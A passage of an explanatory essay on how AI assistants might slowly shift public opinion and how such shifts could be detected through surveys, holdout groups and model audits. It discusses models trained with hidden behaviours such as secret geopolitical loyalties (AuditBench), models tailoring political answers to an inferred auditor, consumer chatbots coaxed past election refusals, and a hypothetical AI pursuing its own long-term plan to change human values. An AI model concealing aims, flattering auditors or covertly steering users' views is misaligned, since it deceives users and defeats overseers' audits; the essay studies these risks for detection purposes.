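The limits on earlier sponsors don't apply to unplanned influence, because there is no secret to leak and no plan that needs feedback. The record includes such influence. For example, West German television apparently calmed young East Germans, though nobody planned that effect.

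A small but consistent bias in an assistant could also shift opinion without anyone planning it. Suppose a million people ask about a tax, and random variation in the answers moves each person's opinion up or down by 10 points. The average shift would typically be about a hundredth of a point, because the random errors cancel out. But if every answer also moves opinion half a point in the same direction, the average shifts by half a point. Another million conversations with different people would leave that average unchanged. Billions of conversations can therefore spread a small bias widely, but the shift grows larger only if it builds up in the same people. No experiment has yet tested whether that happens with political opinions.

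Small differences in judgement could still matter a lot if people relied on AI to judge each other. Pires and colleagues simulated people who decided whether to help one another based on reputation. They cooperated about 96 percent of the time when observers approved of both helping good people and refusing to help bad ones, but about 24 percent of the time when observers approved only of helping good people. The simulation assumes that everyone fully adopts the same standard, so it is better evidence of what could go wrong than of what probably will.

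One objection to the idea of a slow AI campaign is that people still choose what to read and can reject what they dislike. Scientists did cut back on the notorious word "delve", but it is harder to notice that an argument is missing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry that people will gradually come across a narrower range of arguments as many of them rely on a few similar models. They expect companies to compete on originality in scientific research, but less so in government letters, legal work and everyday questions, where users often prefer safe and consistent answers. The concern is reasonable, but this narrowing would fall well short of a permanent loss of human influence.

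### Whether competing assistants cancel out

Most rival assistants lean the same way on American policy questions. If they leaned in opposite directions, their effects might cancel out. In June 2026 the *Washington Post* put political questions to six models, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results.

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
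|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gab, a right-wing social media platform, says it built Arya on conservative principles, yet Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. The Decoder suggests that Grok leans left because it learned from the same data as its rivals, or from their output. It also cautions that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus, so one-sided answers aren't always biased. In an earlier study described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models from eight companies. On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all of the models leaned left.

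The models can also lean in opposite directions. In October 2026 the research studio Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American elections and told them to name one candidate. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) reports that GPT chose Democrats 97 percent of the time and Grok chose Republicans 92 percent. Those figures leave out refusals and minor candidates. Across all answers, GPT named a Democrat 75 percent of the time and Grok named a Republican 66 percent, calculated from the counts in 林's *AI也有政黨傾向？* (2026).

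Grok's choices seem to have depended heavily on what it found online. *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (Begeek, 2026) reports that Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases without web access, and that the researchers found extra instructions, invisible to the user, in some of its requests. The test used the versions that software developers connect to. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the consumer apps refused to answer the same question, although simple tricks later got them to make recommendations. It also cites a Pew finding that only 8 percent of Americans say they use chatbots for information about elections.

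The effects of AI assistants with opposite leanings cancel out only if they move similar numbers of people by similar amounts. Suppose 60 percent of the public use an assistant that moves them 2 points to the left, and 20 percent use one that moves them 2 points to the right. The average then moves 0.8 points to the left. If the public were split evenly between the two, the average would stay the same, but the gap between the two groups would grow by 4 points. Competition between assistants could therefore keep a country's average opinion from shifting while making the country more divided.

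### Limits that AI leaves in place

People would still compare what an AI said with what they saw around them, as East Germans could compare lessons about socialism with empty shops. An assistant would probably have more influence on subjects its users can't check for themselves, such as a distant war or the effects of a trade agreement.

People also hear from friends, employers and the news, and they give any one source only part of their attention. Persuasive effects fade. Daily use of a popular assistant could keep renewing them, which is an advantage over a magazine or a swarm. But even years of classroom teaching worked best when the lessons fitted what pupils already believed.

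### Ranking the threats by evidence

The tilted assistant has the strongest evidence behind it. People have repeatedly altered what a widely used chatbot says, and randomised experiments show that slanted output can change opinions. But no study has shown that a deliberate tilt caused a lasting change in ordinary users' views.

The modest version of unsteered drift comes second. Chatbots have changed how people write and, to a lesser extent, how they speak, and many models share political leanings that their makers don't appear to have coordinated. It is unknown whether any of this changes people's values. The claim that people could permanently lose influence over their culture has much weaker support, because it concerns a future in which machines produce and select most culture, and no past society offers a test of that.

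AI-staffed fronts rank third, although attempts to build them are easy to document. AI has so far helped operators publish more, but there is little sign that it has increased their influence on opinions. This threat would rank higher if an experiment showed that a small group of AI personas could shift a norm in a real community, and that the shift lasted after they left.

The AI with its own aims comes last. This scenario requires an aim that survives repeated retraining, and the secretive version also requires a long period in which one system dominates. There appears to be no documented case of an AI carrying out a long-term plan to change human values. That is weak reassurance, because capable AI systems have existed for only a few years and a plan meant to take decades would barely have begun.

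## How a slow shift could be detected

Investigators exposed most earlier covert campaigns by finding out who ran them. None of the campaigns below came to light because someone noticed a change in public opinion.

| Campaign | Began | Strong evidence | Time hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco industry's manufactured doubt | 1953 | 1990s | About 40 years | Lawsuits that forced the companies to release internal papers |
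| CIA's Congress for Cultural Freedom | 1950 | 1966–67 | 16 years | Newspaper reports, a dismissed fundraiser's memo, and reporters who traced the foundations |
| KGB stories in the Indian press | 1975 or earlier | After 1992 | At least 17 years | Files that a defecting archivist had copied |
| Soviet AIDS story | 1983 | 1992 | 9 years | An admission by Russia's intelligence chief, and later the Bulgarian and East German archives |
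| International Burke Institute | February 2025 | August 2026 | 18 months | An AI company's logs |
| Iran's invented journalists | July 2025 | October 2026 | 15 months | An AI company's logs |

People often suspected these campaigns years before there was proof. The Congress for Cultural Freedom was rumoured to have American funding from its first year, and American officials were denying the Soviet story that the US had created AIDS while the story was still spreading.

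OpenAI exposed the last two operations much sooner, but this doesn't mean that detection has improved. ChatGPT was less than four years old at the time, so no campaign that depended on it could have stayed hidden for as long as the Congress did. The table also leaves out campaigns that nobody has exposed.

### Traces that an AI-run campaign would leave

A campaign run by AI would employ fewer people who could leak or defect, and reporters would have less spending to trace. But it might leave more written evidence, because people who use a chatbot for office work give its maker a copy of that work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an operation whose operators invented American and Chinese immigrant personas and had ChatGPT polish their work reports. Those reports revealed how the operators were trying to avoid detection.

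Small mistakes can also give operators away. In the Burke Institute case, OpenAI found a text that called Germany's "traffic light" coalition "svetofor", which means traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages. Someone had probably machine-translated the text from a Slavic original. Better translation software will make such slips rarer.

One company's logs may show only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that operators may use different AI models at different stages of their work.

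If a company biased its own assistant, the evidence would be in the company's training data, instructions to the model and employees' messages. A whistleblower or a lawsuit could expose it, though the cigarette companies' internal documents took decades to become public. An AI pursuing its own aims would have no payroll or correspondence, and unplanned drift has no organiser. To detect either, researchers would have to look for the change in people or for its source in the model.

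### Surveys of the population

The obvious method is to ask the public the same questions every year. It is slow because each survey samples only some people, so the results vary by chance even when opinion stays the same. The standard error measures this variation. A study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, if the change is 2.8 times the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applies this rule to AI models, and it works equally well for surveys.

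Suppose 3,000 people answer each of two surveys, and about half of them agree with some statement. The standard error of the difference between the surveys is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 3,000) = 0.0129, or 1.29 percentage points. The smallest change they can reliably detect is therefore 2.8 × 1.29 = 3.6 points. Opinion drifting by half a point a year would take about seven years to move that far. Repeating the survey every year and fitting a straight line to the results would shorten the wait only to six years. Detecting the drift after one year would require about 157,000 people in each survey.

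Surveying the same 3,000 people each time is more efficient, because most people's answers change little. If the answers in the two surveys had a correlation of 0.7, the smallest detectable change would fall to about 2 points, or four years of drift. But panel members age and drop out, and the panel misses people who become adults after it begins, whose values may differ most from those of earlier generations.

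Even a clear shift would not reveal its cause. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 86 publications on how generative AI might harm public information. Only nine claimed to measure any impact, and all nine relied on one-off experiments. Lai and colleagues stress that researchers need a baseline from before the change. For example, to test whether fake AI-written papers will erode trust in science, researchers would need to know how many unreliable papers journals used to reject or retract, and how much the public used to trust science. For many opinions, a baseline from before chatbots exists only if a long-running survey happened to include the right question.

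Researchers could compare places that adopted an AI assistant at different times, as they compared towns with and without Fox News. This will get harder as fewer people remain unexposed.

Surveys might detect a change in norms earlier if they also asked people what they think most others believe. A swarm of AI personas that imitates a majority should affect those guesses before it changes many private opinions. If support for a policy stayed at 40 percent while the average guess of that support rose from 40 to 55 percent, something would be distorting people's perception of public opinion. The cause could be ordinary news coverage rather than a swarm.

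### Holdout groups

An AI company could identify the cause more directly with a holdout group, meaning users whom it deliberately leaves without a feature so that it can measure the feature's effect on everyone else. Suppose the company wants to detect a half-point shift on a 100-point opinion scale, and individual opinions have a standard deviation of 30. It would need about 56,000 people in each group:

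people per group = 2 × (2.8 × 30 / 0.5)² = 56,448

Asking people for their opinions beforehand would reduce the number of people needed. If their earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.8, about 20,000 people per group would be enough.

A company can run such an experiment for years, as Facebook has. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company has shown almost no adverts to a random 0.5 percent of its users since 2013. Facebook assigns people to this group when they sign up, and they don't know they are in it. Facebook had 2.9 billion users in 2022, so the group would have contained about 14.5 million people.

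That year, Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed 53,166 users in 13 countries, including 13,449 from the group without adverts. To measure how much people valued Facebook, they offered them money to give it up for a month, and found no significant difference between the groups. They did not ask about political opinions, but a survey of that size could have detected a shift of about 0.8 points on the opinion scale in the example above.

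Long experiments can also reveal effects that short ones underestimate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment on the music service Pandora, in which listeners reacted to extra adverts three times as strongly as a month-long test would have suggested.

Outsiders would struggle to match this, because they would have to recruit more than 110,000 people and get half of them to change how they use an assistant for months. Even the largest study of AI persuasion had fewer participants, and they typically had only one short conversation each. Studies of repeated use over days or weeks have had about a thousand participants. Split into two groups, a sample of that size could reliably detect only shifts of about 5 points or more on the same scale.

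The company would also have to choose what the holdout group gets instead. People left without an assistant may use a rival's. If they get last year's version, the experiment measures only how the two versions differ, and it will show no effect if both lean the same way. A version trained to present both sides would be a better comparison. Even then, users who dislike their version may leave, and the people who remain in the two groups may no longer be comparable.

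A company that had tilted its assistant on purpose would have little reason to run the experiment or publish the result. Even in the Facebook study, five of the seven researchers worked for its parent company during the research.

### Audits of political and moral leanings

Questioning an AI model is much cheaper than surveying its users. In an audit, people systematically test a model for bias or hidden aims. If auditors repeat the same test on each new version, they can measure a shift in the model's behaviour before it affects many people.

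Current political audits are mostly too coarse to detect a slow shift. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models on role-played conversations in 20 scenarios, on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven models scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, but its answers varied so much between scenarios that this could have been chance. With 20 scenarios, the test could reliably detect a lean in Grok only if it was at least about 19 points, so it would miss a tilt that grew by a point or two with each version.

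A model's answers also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models leaned left on three political tests when the prompt gave no hint about the questioner. On most of 1,540 survey questions, every model's answers were closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans. But when the prompt suggested that the questioner was conservative, the models moved to the right, and shifts to the right were eight times as large as shifts to the left. The models that leaned furthest left by default tended to move the most.

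An audit that asks questions without giving any details about the user may measure what a model tells a presumed researcher, while conservative users get different answers. Auditors could reduce this problem by repeating each question while posing as many different kinds of users.

Kaplan's method is better suited to tracking small changes. One of its tests has 30 questions on whether a model would seek more resources or influence than its task needs, each asked in six wordings. Each version of a model answers the full set twice, and the difference between the two sets of answers indicates how much variation is due to chance. The smallest change the test could detect was about 3 points in a model that answered consistently and about 6.5 to 11 points in less consistent models. Detecting a 5-point change in the less consistent models would take 50 to 140 questions. Most of the noise came from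 randomness in the models' answers, so adding questions would help more than using a better AI to score them.

Kaplan also found that a single overall score can miss a change in one kind of behaviour. Political audits should therefore report each subject separately, since a model could shift on immigration alone. An audit can also miss a change if it tests only one setting. After Kaplan trained a small model mostly on harmful medical advice, the model seemed unchanged when it reasoned before answering, but with reasoning switched off it gave the responsible answer 30 points less often.

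### Searches for hidden aims

A model deliberately given a bias might not admit it when asked. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues created 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret geopolitical loyalties or opposition to AI regulation. An AI auditor questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. One of the guesses was right in 35.5 percent of attempts, or 58 percent when the auditor had the most useful extra tool. Without extra tools, the auditor identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17.

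The auditor knew that every model contained something hidden, which a real auditor would not know. The success rates also don't show how often it would have wrongly flagged a model with nothing hidden.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did include a model with no hidden behaviour for comparison in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They trained models on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but let only a small part of each model change. Models that already had the tendency picked up the behaviour more easily. The method distinguished seven of the AuditBench models from the ordinary model they were based on, even though the training examples only resembled the hidden behaviours.

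Auditors using this method don't need to know which questions bring out the behaviour, but they must suspect the right behaviour and have permission to train the model. The test was fairly easy, because Kane and colleagues chose models that displayed their behaviours clearly. They have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

### Why rare biases produce so many false alarms

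*Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) measured how often AI judges raise false alarms. The judges read thousands of chatbot answers, half of which contained one of ten kinds of manipulation, including political slant and false claims that most people agree with a view.

| Judge | Manipulative answers missed | Innocent answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, told what to look for | 12% | 10% |
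| GPT-4.1, not told | 20% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4, not told | 27% | 10% |
| o3, not told | 52% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4, not told | 2% | 66% |

False alarms become a much bigger problem when manipulation is rare. Suppose GPT-5.4 checks 10,000 answers, of which 100 are slanted. It catches 73 of those but also flags 990 of the other 9,900. Only about one flagged answer in 15 is slanted, so people would have to read more than a thousand answers to find the 73. For half of the flagged answers to be slanted, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10 percent to about 0.7 percent. Srivastav and colleagues conclude that laws against manipulative AI, such as the European Union's AI Act, are hard to enforce with current methods. They made the manipulation in their test obvious, so a subtle slant would probably be harder to catch.

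Auditors could avoid part of this problem by comparing versions of a model instead of judging single answers. In the example, GPT-5.4 would flag 10 percent of the answers from a clean version and 10.6 percent from the slanted one. Auditors could reliably detect that difference with about 37,000 answers from each version. The judge's mistakes mostly cancel out if it makes them equally often for both versions, as Kaplan also argues. Auditors would learn that something had changed, but not which answers were slanted. They would also need a clean earlier version, which may not exist if the slant was there from the start.

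### Why audits expire

AI companies can change or replace a model without changing its name, so an old audit may not describe the model people now use. In September 2025, Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked four models to decide how much to invest in a start-up, varying only the founder's name and university. A year later, two of the models had been retired, one was no longer available through the same service, and only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still answered under its old name.

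GPT-4.1 received the same prompts both times, but its overall pattern of biases had changed significantly. For example, it no longer preferred founders with French names over those with White American names. No single change passed Facchini's strictest statistical test, and the results can't show whether OpenAI had altered the model or only the way it ran. Every model still favoured graduates of elite universities each time Facchini ran the original pitch.

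AI companies often give little warning of changes. Facchini found that their stated notice periods ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each had a six-month policy but gave three months' notice before retiring a model in the study. On 8 October 2026, Google announced in its changelog that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model's answers included no notice of the switch, so an auditor who missed the announcement could have tested the wrong model. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year, longer than any of these notice periods. Facchini recommends that every answer include the exact version of the model that produced it, and that any change to a model trigger a new audit.

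Expiry is an even bigger problem for research on slow shifts. By the time surveys detected a drift of half a point a year, the models that might have caused it would have been replaced many times. Researchers could still test the old models if companies kept them. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, for as long as the company exists. An archive would also need the instructions and filters used with the models at the time. On 1 July 2026, for example, Anthropic brought back Fable 5 with the same weights but a new safety filter.

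### Access for outside researchers

Outsiders can question a public chatbot, but they usually can't see its earlier versions, its training data or what people ask it. In January 2026 Schroeder and colleagues proposed an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would collect evidence of influence campaigns and publish verified reports. Approved researchers would analyse data in a secure setting that protected users' privacy. Companies would have to disclose promptly when they flagged an account for coordinated deception, and AI developers would submit their models to standard tests of persuasiveness.

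The proposal mainly targets swarms of fake accounts on social media. To study a tilted assistant, researchers would also need old models and a representative sample of the questions people ask. If they were allowed to train a model, they could use the method of Kane and colleagues, who point out that some companies already sell training services and could adapt them for audits.

AI companies now publish more than they used to, but mostly about how other people misuse their models. OpenAI has issued misuse reports since 2024, including one on 25 February 2026 and another on 8 October. Anthropic published a misuse report in September 2026. xAI has published Grok's system prompts since the "white genocide" incident in May 2025, and Google's changelog gives the dates of model changes. None of these publications measures whether an assistant changes its users' opinions, although the companies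 are best placed to find out.

### How monitoring could be abused

Measuring a society's values is itself risky, because a government or company that knows what people believe can use the information to control them. The East German survey behind the study of West German television measured young people's loyalty to a regime that punished dissent. According to its leaked documents, GoLaxy compiled profiles of American politicians. A company that combined political surveys with private chatbot conversations could build far more detailed profiles.

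Monitoring could also discredit genuine movements. Values change for good reasons, and a system that flags unusual shifts would have flagged the one against smoking in offices. Someone has to decide which shifts to investigate, and people who dislike a change have a motive to blame it on manipulation.

Schroeder and colleagues warn that governments could use badly designed rules to punish particular platforms, and that official AI tools for countering propaganda could suppress dissent. They propose that platforms look for suspicious coordination between accounts, so that no official body has to judge whether posts are true. But they concede that genuine protests can also produce sudden bursts of similar posts.

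The objection is strongest against tracking individuals and much weaker against anonymous surveys, which pollsters have run openly for decades. It barely applies to audits of models, because these need no information about citizens. An audit can still become political if a government decides which answers count as neutral. Comparing a model's answers with those of its own earlier version avoids much of that dispute, because auditors can measure how much the answers have changed without agreeing on what they should be.

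Audits can't show whether people have changed, and the experiments that could show it require asking users what they believe, which puts their privacy at risk. An independent body could reduce that risk by running the survey itself. The company would tell it which version of the AI each person used, but would not share their conversations. The body would tell the company only the average difference in answers between the groups.
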